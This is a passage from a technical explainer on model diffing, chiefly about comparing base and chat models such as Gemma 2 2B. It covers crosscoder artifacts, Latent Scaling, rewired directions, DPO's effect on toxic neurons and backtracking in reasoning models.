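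The ratio test can reject a weak feature that fine-tuning added. If the chat model wrote to the refusal direction with strength 2 instead of 10, the reconstruction ratio would be 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, and the feature would fail the test. Latent Scaling is therefore more reliable for rejecting false chat-only latents than for finding every genuine one.

### How BatchTopK removes the incentive

A BatchTopK crosscoder has the same encoder and decoders as an L1 crosscoder, but it limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, it scores every latent on every token by multiplying the latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. It keeps the n × k highest-scoring activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token, but a complicated token can use more than a simple one. The training loss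 is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

This loss does not penalize longer decoder vectors. In the shrinkage example, a base vector of length 0.25 removes the error of 0.0625 without adding a penalty, so training keeps it. The relative norm difference is then its true value, 0.875, and the latent is not chat-only. BatchTopK can still drop a weak feature by not selecting its latent. But a latent has one activation for both models, so the feature disappears from both reconstructions and does not look specific to either.

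Decoupling now has a disadvantage, because every active latent uses up part of the budget. In the "speaker declines" example, where the L1 penalties tied, the decoupled pair uses 60 extra activations that could have reduced the error elsewhere, although it still saves one dictionary entry. The rule should therefore make decoupling less likely as long as the dictionary has room.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it favours a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over a chat-specific latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0 and does nothing for the base model. They removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed both ratio tests. The preference for shared latents therefore seems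 to help prevent false chat-only ones. The drawback, according to Dumas and colleagues, is that a chat-specific latent has to be disproportionately important to be included, so the crosscoder may miss subtler differences.

### The two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and were trained on the same 200 million tokens, half from web text and half from chats.

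| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on held-out text | About 84% | About 88% |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
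| Latents with ratios below 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

Two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false by the most lenient standard in use, and the 1,437 base-only latents almost disappeared under BatchTopK. Many of the features that fine-tuning seemed to delete were probably the other halves of decoupled concepts, as the near-equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models had suggested. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no chat-only latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a base-only or shared latent, whereas the L1 crosscoder had such pairs.

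The size of the apparent improvement depends on the cut-off. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 23 times as many qualifying latents as the L1 crosscoder at a ratio of 0.2, but only 10% more at 0.8, so the difference is mostly in latents with strong evidence of specificity. The L1 crosscoder has many latents that are somewhat stronger in the chat model but appear absent from the base model under the norm score.

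To compare the rankings fairly, Minder and colleagues took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences (norm scores). More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried. Over 3,000 of these BatchTopK latents have a norm score below 0.9, so the comparison tests whether the score ranks latents correctly, not whether 0.9 is the right cut-off. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm score correlates strongly with the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73). But the usual cut-off of 0.9 is strict, and it excludes at least 167 of the 301 latents with ratios below 0.2.

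In the L1 crosscoder, the norm score is a poor guide even to the latents that are chat-specific. A latent that is active when a user requests information the model cannot have had the 36th lowest error ratio among the 3,176 chat-only latents, but ranked only 2,598th by norm score. An auditor working down the norm score ranking would have read through most of the artifacts before reaching it.

Latent Scaling gave similar results on an earlier L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same layer of the same models. Many of its 265 chat-only latents had high error ratios, a sign of shrinkage, although some were clearly distinct from the shared latents. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one training run.

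### Testing latents in a hybrid model

Latent Scaling both exposed the L1 crosscoder's mistakes and graded its replacement, so a different kind of evidence is valuable. If the chat-specific latents really hold what fine-tuning added, then adding them to the base model's activations should make the output more like the chat model's. Minder and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They ran the base model up to layer 13 and added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …, to its activations.
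2. They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
3. They compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model, using KL divergence.

The KL divergence here is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the hybrid's probability for a token, q is the chat model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives the first a probability of 90%. If the hybrid gives it 50% with no latents added to the base activations, the divergence is 0.51. If adding some latents raises this to 75%, the divergence falls to 0.09, an 82% reduction.

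The reductions in divergence from two separate parts of a change can add up to far more than 100%, so a reduction of 82% doesn't mean that the latents capture 82% of the change. For example, moving a probability from 50% to 75% covers exactly half of the distance to 90% in log-odds, yet it reduces the divergence by 82%. The other half on its own would also reduce it by 82%.

The experiment used 512 user requests with responses written by the chat model. Minder and colleagues measured the divergence over whole responses and over the second to tenth tokens. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as high on those early tokens as over whole responses, which agrees with earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes the start of a response most.

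Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, reduced the divergence by 59% over all tokens and by 78% over the first nine. The two crosscoders captured almost the same amount of the behavioural difference on this test, but the sparsity rule affected how they divided it among latents.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores reduced the divergence on early tokens by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by norm score did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by their two scaling ratios instead, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result on early tokens. So the L1 crosscoder had found chat-specific latents, but the norm score could not identify them. This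 is the best evidence that Latent Scaling measures something about the models and not just about the dictionaries.

The test also showed that both crosscoders miss a lot. Minder and colleagues combined the base reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of the chat activations that no latent explains. Over whole responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had. Dumas and colleagues put both reductions at about 60%. On the first nine tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. The dictionaries are thus fairly good at describing how the chat model begins an answer but leave at least half of its behavior unexplained in the rest. Any list of new features from such a crosscoder is incomplete, and an auditor cannot tell from the list what is missing. A dictionary trained directly on the difference between the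 two models' activations recovered 88% in a similar test, so the gap is partly a weakness of crosscoders.

The KL test's design limits what it can establish about novelty in two ways. First, the chat model's later layers process the modified activations, so the test doesn't measure changes that fine-tuning made in those layers. Second, the crosscoder's encoder computes the latent activations from both the base and chat models' activations. If fine-tuning had only made an old direction active on new inputs, adding that direction on those inputs would reduce the divergence just as a new direction would.

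### What the surviving latents detect

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents mostly relate to acting as a chatbot. Minder and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each latent from the text that activated it, then tested that hypothesis on pairs of prompts they wrote.

| Apparent meaning | Prompt with a high activation | Similar prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|
| User states something false | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
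| Question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model cannot have | The current gold price (52) | What determines the gold price (0) |
| Request for a detailed answer | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Request for a summary | Summarise a passage (101) | Critique the same passage (17) |

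Other latents respond to jokes, requests to rewrite a text, questions that leave out necessary information, and several kinds of harmful request. One is active after the model has refused. Chat-tuning could plausibly add these, and the close pairs make it less likely that the latents respond only to a topic or a word.

For a broader comparison, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent, which was automatically scored on how well it distinguished texts that activated the latent from texts with similar meaning that did not. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those with the highest scaling ratios scored much lower than the rest, while the BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable whatever their ratios. Noise and artifacts therefore seem to explain why early researchers struggled to interpret so many "new" features.

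Steering gives weaker support. The chat model refused to explain how to make cheese in two steered responses, but went on to answer in both. The stereotype latent worked best at five times the highest activation seen in the data, so the experiment shows its effect at a strength the model may never reach on its own.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Template tokens account for 97% of the activations of the latent that responds to a previous refusal, and 16% for one that detects false statements. Minder and colleagues then tested these tokens without a dictionary, by giving the hybrid the chat model's true activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, as good as or slightly better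 than adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the chat and base models at layer 13 is therefore concentrated on a few tokens per conversation.

This makes it harder to say what counts as "new". The base model had little reason to learn what these markers mean. If a latent for summary requests is active mainly on a marker, fine-tuning may have only taught the model to store the request there. The base model could still recognise the request a few tokens earlier, on the words themselves, and the latent's ratio on the marker would be near zero anyway. Testing this would mean comparing the models over the whole prompt, not only token by token.

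### Other models and other kinds of fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 chat models and two models with narrower training. One of the narrower models was a medical model built from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Nvidia had trained with extended reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Both were built from models that had already been fine-tuned, so the latents being checked were those that seemed exclusive to the later version.

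| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share with a ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share with a ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None to test |

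The L1 crosscoders fail consistently, and they do worst where fine-tuning probably changed the least. With few genuine differences to find, nearly all the latents they labeled chat-only were artifacts. The evidence for BatchTopK is good for Llama, although its error rate there was well above the 0.7% on Gemma. For the last two models, BatchTopK had no false positives because it labeled no latents chat-only.

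An empty list could mean that fine-tuning added no directions at the layer examined, or that the crosscoder failed to find them. The medical model had 13 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.2, so the norm cut-off excluded at least some candidates there. The reinforcement-learning model had no such latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* also gives reason to suspect missed features. It tested BatchTopK crosscoders as baselines on ten narrow fine-tunes with known changes in behaviour. With 200 active latents per token, they produced a latent that could explain and steer the changed behaviour in five of the ten cases, and with 400 they did so in four. Allowing more active latents did not help, which fits the idea that shared latents crowd out a small change.

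## Old directions with new triggers or new effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without adding any direction, by changing what activates the base model's existing directions (new triggers) or what later layers do with them (new effects). Both changes are rewiring. Barez and colleagues treat rewiring as part of model diffing, which they define to include differences in how two models use shared features as well as features exclusive to one. Most tools for finding new features have trouble distinguishing rewiring from creating new features.

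### How training rewires a direction

In the amplification example, a component read one property and wrote along d. Suppose it can read two, and writes along d with strength a = w(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂), where x₁ measures whether somebody in the text turns down a request and x₂ measures whether a user asks for something dangerous. In the base model, w = 1, r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so dangerous requests don't affect a. If fine-tuning raises r₂ to 1, the component also writes along d after dangerous requests, while its strength on stories and letters stays the same.

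Fine-tuning can change a direction's effect just as locally. In the refusal example, it would only have to change a later component that reads d so that the component promotes "I can't help with that" instead of the forum moderator's warning.

Such changes should be easy to make in training, for the same reason that weak directions are easy to strengthen. The strength a changes with r₂ at the rate w·x₂, which is 1·x₂ here even though r₂ is zero. Gradient descent can therefore attach a new trigger to a direction that some component already writes to, provided that component is not completely switched off on the new input. This is a reason to expect a lot of rewiring in fine-tuned models, but not an estimate of how much there is.

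Rewiring an old direction looks like creating a new feature because a latent combines a vector with a rule for when it is active, so an old vector with a new rule becomes a new dictionary entry. Crosscoders make this confusion worse because each latent has one activation shared by both models. If a direction is active on different inputs in the two models, the crosscoder can only represent the difference with separate latents.

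### Two explanations for the same ratio

Latent Scaling exposes many false chat-only latents, but it can't distinguish an old direction with a new trigger from a new direction. Its formula multiplies each projection by the latent's activation, which leaves out tokens where the latent is inactive. Suppose the base model writes along d with strength 1 on 40 tokens from letters declining an invitation, and the chat model writes along d with the same strength on 60 tokens that follow dangerous questions. The chat-only latent is active only on those 60 tokens, where the base model's projections are zero. So β is 1 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, and ν is 0, as it would be for a direction the base model never used.

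A ratio between 0 and 1 is ambiguous in another way. For example, a latent might be active on 100 tokens, with strength 1 on each in the chat model.

| What fine-tuning did | Base model's strength along d | Sum over the 100 tokens | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a weak direction five times stronger | 0.2 on every token | 20 | 0.2 |
| Added triggers to a direction already at full strength | 1 on 20 tokens, 0 on 80 | 20 | 0.2 |

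In general, ν is the product of the base model's relative strength and the fraction of tokens on which it has that strength.

Even this rule holds only if the latent has the same activation wherever it is active. Suppose instead that the activation is 2 on some of the 100 tokens and 1 on the rest, and that the base model fully matches the chat model on 20 tokens. If those are the only 20 tokens with activation 2, ν is 80/160, or 0.5. If they are the only 20 with activation 1, ν is 20/340, or 0.06. So the same overlap can put a latent well above or well below the usual cut-offs.

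The individual projections usually contain enough information to tell whether the base model has a direction weakly on every token or at full strength on only some. Suppose the direction's strength in the chat model is 10 and interference spreads projections with a standard deviation of 2, the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B. If the base model has the direction at a fifth of that strength on every token, its projections cluster around 2. If it has the direction at full strength on a fifth of the tokens, most projections cluster around 0 and the rest around 10. The mean is 2 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first and about 4.5 in the second. A plot of the projections shows this difference, but ν alone does not.

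The cut-offs for chat-specific latents also let through a lot of rewiring. Suppose both models write along d at full strength on 45 of the latent's 100 tokens, and a base-only latent reconstructs the base model's share. The error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.45, just under its limit of 0.5, so the latent passes even though the base model already has the direction.

Minder and colleagues call it "a significant limitation" that they cannot tell novel latents from "existing latents that have merely shifted their activation patterns", and they attribute this to the crosscoder architecture. But the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder have no near-twins, which is fair evidence that most of the 134 are not old directions with new triggers. If the base model still used those directions on other text, and a single latent captured that use, a near-twin should exist. This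 evidence doesn't cover cases where the base model's use is spread over several latents, or is too rare in the training text for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it.

### Why the two sides have equal numbers

Rewiring may also explain why crosscoders on Anthropic's models repeatedly found nearly as many base-only latents as chat-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic features that were rarely active in both models at once. They had in mind a base model with a feature for an assistant refusing. In the fine-tuned model, the corresponding feature also carries context from the user's request, or tends to be active alongside a feature for that context.

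An L1 crosscoder tends to split such a direction into two exclusive latents, however often both models use it on the same tokens, because this saves a dictionary entry. With BatchTopK, adding a third, shared latent saves one activation for each token on which both models use the direction. An overlap of 60 tokens saves 60 activations, but an overlap of 5 saves only 5, which is seldom enough to justify the extra entry. BatchTopK should therefore also split a direction in two when fine-tuning has changed nearly all of its triggers.

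Each direction split in this way adds one latent to each side, so a model that changed mostly by moving triggers would produce matching counts. Fine-tuning that only adds triggers may not. If the base model writes to d on 60 tokens and the chat model writes to it on the same 60 and 30 more, a shared latent and a chat-only latent fit the data with 90 activations, while an exclusive pair needs 150. L1 penalizes both solutions equally, but BatchTopK favors the shared one, which adds a latent to the chat side only. If rewiring causes the symmetry, many directions must have lost old triggers as they gained new ones.

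Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call the synthetic test crude and claim only that it offers a plausible partial explanation. They also note that the replication on Gemma 2 2B by Kissane and colleagues had no such symmetry, and suspect the cause is particular to Anthropic's models or training data. Another of their experiments rules out the possibility that the symmetry was a by-product of muddled latents. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. To reduce this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced their two decoder vectors to be identical, and applied only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty to them. The exclusive latents were then active less often and were easier to interpret, but the symmetry remained.

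### Tied crosscoders

A tied crosscoder addresses the problem by letting one concept be active at different times in the two models. Its latents come in groups of three, with a shared activation fˢ, a base activation fᵇ and a chat activation fᶜ. The latents in each group share two decoder vectors, d for the base model and d′ for the chat model. The group contributes (fˢ + fᵇ)d to the base model's reconstruction and (fˢ + fᶜ)d′ to the chat model's.

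If fˢ is never active, the group is just two unrelated exclusive latents. If it is often active, it links d and d′ to a single concept, and the other two activations record where only one model uses that concept. To encourage use of the shared activation, the design multiplies the penalty on the separate activations by a factor η greater than 1. In the earlier example, both models write to the "speaker declines" direction on 60 tokens, the chat model alone on 30, and the base model alone on 10. With η = 2, the penalty is 60 × 2 + 2 × (30 + 10) = 200 if the group uses its shared activation and 2 × (90 + 70) = 320 if it doesn't. Without η, the two penalties were equal, which allowed decoupling.

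The group also measures novelty by dividing the number of tokens with a chat activation by the number with a shared activation. In the example, this ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. It has no upper limit for a direction that only the chat model uses.

In a preliminary trial on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 groups and η = 2, some groups were interpretable. In one, the chat activation marked an assistant declining a request, while the base activation marked refusals in question-and-answer text. In another, the chat activation also marked refusals, but the base activation marked legal and medical disclaimers, which suggests that the chat model's refusal draws on several kinds of text that the base model knew. No chat activation appeared to be entirely new, since each group was active in both models on more tokens than in the chat model alone. But a high η also pushes unrelated concepts into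 the same group, so this result may come from the setting, which a trial with a lower η would test. The design still cannot detect changes of effect, because a direction that is unchanged and has the same triggers needs only the shared activation.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

A circuit is the set of components that carries out a particular task. Studying circuits can reveal what dictionaries miss, because it involves tracing information from one component to the next. Most of the circuits below consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens.

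Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes and asks for the contents of one box. To find the circuit for this task, they replaced the signal one attention head passes to another with the signal it passes on a prompt with random boxes and objects, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. After pruning, 72 heads remained. Some find the position of the box in the list, others carry that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to look up the object. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

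| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit of 72 heads recovers 88% or 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero, and guessing gives 14%. But most of the accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 points, and the 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of them. When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred more that do the same jobs.

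The last experiment by Prakash and colleagues is the most informative. They ran Llama-7B and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic on the same prompt, then copied the outputs of the look-up heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level. Its later layers could use the improved signal without fine-tuning, so the signal must have arrived along directions they already read. Fine-tuning changed which heads write the information and how well they do it, but the effects of those directions stayed the same. The evidence covers one task and one base model, and Prakash and colleagues say more of both are needed to learn whether this is typical.

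### Toxicity that preference training bypassed

Fine-tuning can also remove triggers. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely and rejected ones less likely. They used 24,576 pairs of continuations, one harmless and one toxic in each pair. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

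Lee and colleagues looked for the change in the model's neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it is active, and a value vector, which it adds to the activation. They trained a toxicity probe that was 94% accurate on held-out comments and found the 128 value vectors most similar to it. Many of these promote insults and obscenities. DPO left them almost unchanged, and every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons were less active because small changes across the earlier layers moved the activations away from their keys. Suppose a neuron with key k is active when its dot product with the activation h is above zero, and k·h is 1 on some prompt. If 200 earlier neurons each lower k·h by 0.01, it falls to −1 and the neuron switches off, although no single change is noticeable. Someone comparing activations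 would conclude that fine-tuning had deleted a feature, although the weights that produce it are still there.

Lee and colleagues tested this by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the old vectors still have their old effects. It is weaker evidence that the lost triggers caused the drop in toxicity, because the larger keys also make each neuron ten times as responsive wherever it was already active.

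Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that part of the explanation and found it incomplete. In GPT-2 medium and three newer models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. Applying only the shifts that reduce toxicity matched DPO or came close to it, and surpassed it in two models. This test leaves out the shifts that increase toxicity, which makes the larger reductions less surprising.

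The correction gives no reason to think DPO erased anything, since the value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. But it does affect auditing. Lee and colleagues' account suggests that an auditor could check a few neurons whose triggers have moved. If Yang and colleagues are right, most of the change in the newer models is spread too thinly to find by checking any list of neurons.

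### Backtracking, and a direction the base model could not use

The clearest case of a new effect comes from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* studied backtracking, in which such a model stops, often with a "Wait", and tries another approach. The reasoning model was its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

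The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning text. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations in a window of 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector. The base model did not backtrack when they added either vector to it.

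So the base model forms something like this direction when it reads the text, but its later layers do not turn it into backtracking. The vector does not directly raise the probability of "Wait" or "But", so it probably represents something more abstract, such as doubt about the current approach. In the paper's own checks, the direction was present in many contexts and did not reliably predict backtracking, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Adding random noise also produced some backtracking, though much less. The result comes from a single reasoning model.

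Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied a broader version of the question in nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences of each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model's activations.

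| Reasoning model's training | Share of the gap in mathematics scores that the steered base model closed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (4 pairs) | About 76% |
| Imitation of another model's reasoning (4 pairs) | About 11% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (1 pair) | About 20% |

In the reinforcement-learning pairs, steering touched only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform (new triggers, in the terms used here), while imitation installs new steps. But the experiment gives the base model a lot of help, since the whole reasoning model determines when to steer. It also trains the steering vectors, so a vector that works may not be one the base model would ever produce by itself. The low figure for imitation could mean that 5 to 15 vectors are too few to bring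 out the base model's existing abilities. The larger base models in that group recovered 15% to 20%, while the two smallest recovered essentially nothing.

One of those two smallest is the Llama pair from the backtracking study, so the experiments agree where they overlap. That base model had a backtracking direction, but steering did not make it backtrack or reason like its fine-tuned version.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found a difference between the two kinds of training, but drew a stronger conclusion about creation. They traced circuits on mathematics problems before and after training and counted the attention heads that appeared only in the later circuit. Imitation and ordinary supervised training added many such heads, though about two-thirds of the base circuit's heads stayed in use after imitation. Reinforcement learning added few, and these appeared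 and disappeared as the reward changed. Park and colleagues describe the added heads as emergent.

All of those heads existed in the base model, however, so "emergent" can only mean that a head does a new job in this task. The method also used each model's own style of answer as the normal input and the other's as the corrupted one, so part of the difference between the circuits may come from the text. Switching the new heads off gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The new heads take part in the models' reasoning, but these tests do not show that the models need them.

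### Whether a new trigger makes a new feature

One argument for counting an old direction with new triggers or effects as a new feature is that the model computes something new. A chat model that declines to explain bomb-making performs a function that its base model did not, even if every direction involved is old. A model with 10,000 features has about 100 million ordered pairs of them, and fine-tuning could in principle connect any pair so that one activates the other. If only new directions counted as new features, fine-tuning could change behaviour in almost any way without creating one, just as a new program may use only existing instructions. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature as a structure whose activation predicts a concept also supports this view in one respect. Under that definition, a direction whose triggers have all changed predicts a different concept and is therefore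 a different feature.

A feature is also defined by its effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active on the word "green" in the same prompt, at similar depths, and that favour similar next words. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged but changed the model's answer when it was asked for the hexadecimal code for green. The two differ in which later features they feed. Anthropic then gave a language model ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change a given answer. The score was 0.457 with examples of the text that activates each feature, 0.446 with the favoured next words and 0.381 with the connected later features, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The gain is modest and the sample is small, but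 the result supports the view that triggers alone are not enough to tell what a feature does.

Fine-tuning usually shifts all the later layers a little, so nearly every direction ends up affecting the output slightly differently. If every change of effect counted as a new feature, nearly every direction would be one. Separating new features from old ones with slightly altered effects would again require a threshold.

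The argument that an old direction with a new trigger is not a new feature rests on what the direction represents. If the later layers have not changed, they respond to the direction as they did before, whatever activates it. A model that learns to activate "speaker declines" after a dangerous question should therefore decline the way people do in the letters and stories it learned from, with apologies and excuses. We can predict this from the base model if we treat the feature as old, but have no reason to expect it if we treat the feature as new. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment is similar, in that narrow training brings out traits that came with the persona. There is also some evidence that such inheritance is common. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve one model's reasoning often keep part of their effect in closely related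 models, which suggests that fine-tuning largely preserves what the directions do.

This argument depends on the later layers, and researchers can test it by putting the fine-tuned model's signal along the direction into the base model and letting the base model's own later layers finish the computation. If the new behaviour appears, the content was already there and fine-tuning only changed when the model uses it. Entity tracking passes this test, and calling its improved signal a new feature seems to add nothing. Backtracking in the Llama model fails it. The direction is old, but fine-tuning taught the model to do something new with it, which a description of the direction alone would leave out.

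## Different dictionaries, different lists of new features

A crosscoder is only one way to find candidates for new features. Latent Scaling needs only a latent's vector and its activations, so researchers can apply it to any dictionary. Minder and colleagues acknowledged that this raises doubt about whether crosscoders are needed. Different dictionaries for the same pair of models also give different lists of the features that fine-tuning added.

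### Four dictionaries for one pair of models

Dumas and colleagues compared their BatchTopK crosscoder with three simpler dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version:

- a base SAE, which they trained on the base model and then ran on the chat model's activations;
- a chat SAE, which they trained on the chat model's activations alone;
- a diff-SAE, which they trained on the difference h′ − h between the two models' activations for the same token.

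They ran Latent Scaling on each dictionary and counted a latent as chat-specific if ν was at most 0.3. The chat SAE and the diff-SAE each found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and these were highly interpretable. The crosscoder's chat-specific latents were active more often than its shared ones, while in the two SAEs both kinds were active about equally often. The crosscoder had probably missed many of the rarer chat features.

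The base SAE's chat-specific latents were not interpretable. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues had used a base model's SAE to find the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues suggest several reasons, including interference from the chat format's template tokens, an SAE that was too small, and a larger gap between the two models. Wang and colleagues had also filtered their latents by steering, which requires knowing in advance what behaviour to look for. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

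The four dictionaries also differ in how much of the behavioural change they capture. In the hybrid-model test described earlier, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each closed about 60% of the KL gap, while the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% and its error 30%. When Dumas and colleagues added only the chat-specific latents, the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE closed 40% to 60%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, so they also trained a smaller version with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension. Its latents with ν up to 0.3 still closed 37% of the gap.

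The diff-SAE has an advantage here because its training target is the quantity that the test replaces. A crosscoder reconstructs each model's whole activation, most of which is the same in both. Suppose an activation has squared length 100 and the difference between the models has squared length 10. A crosscoder that explains 88% of each activation leaves an error of squared length 12 in each model, which is larger than the difference. It therefore reconstructs the difference accurately only to the extent that the two errors cancel. A diff-SAE that explains 82% of the difference leaves an error of squared length 1.8.

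### What each dictionary misses

A better score on the KL test does not make the diff-SAE better at identifying which features are new. The table shows the results of applying Latent Scaling to four hypothetical changes along a direction d, assuming each dictionary has learned a latent for everything it could represent.

| What fine-tuning did | Base SAE | Chat SAE | BatchTopK crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
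|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added d, on 30 tokens | No latent for d | ν = 0 | Chat-only latent, ν = 0 | ν = 0 |
| Doubled the strength of d on 100 tokens | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.5 |
| Kept d on 60 tokens and added 30 new ones | ν = 0.67 | ν = 0.67 | Shared latent, plus a chat-only latent with ν = 0 | ν = 0 |
| Changed only what later layers do with d | ν = 1 | ν = 1 | Shared latent, ν = 1 | No latent for d |

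The dictionaries differ most on new triggers. The chat SAE has one latent for d, which is active on all 90 tokens. The base model already writes to d on 60 of them, so the latent looks mostly shared. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that a chat SAE will struggle to detect latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts. The crosscoder and the diff-SAE detect the 30 new tokens, but they assign them the same ratio as a completely new direction.

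If a diff-SAE latent has a ratio of 0 but the chat SAE has a latent for the same direction with a ratio of 0.67, the direction is probably old and only some of its triggers are new. If both ratios are 0, the direction is more likely to be new. The crosscoder can't distinguish these cases, and running both dictionaries partly makes up for that.

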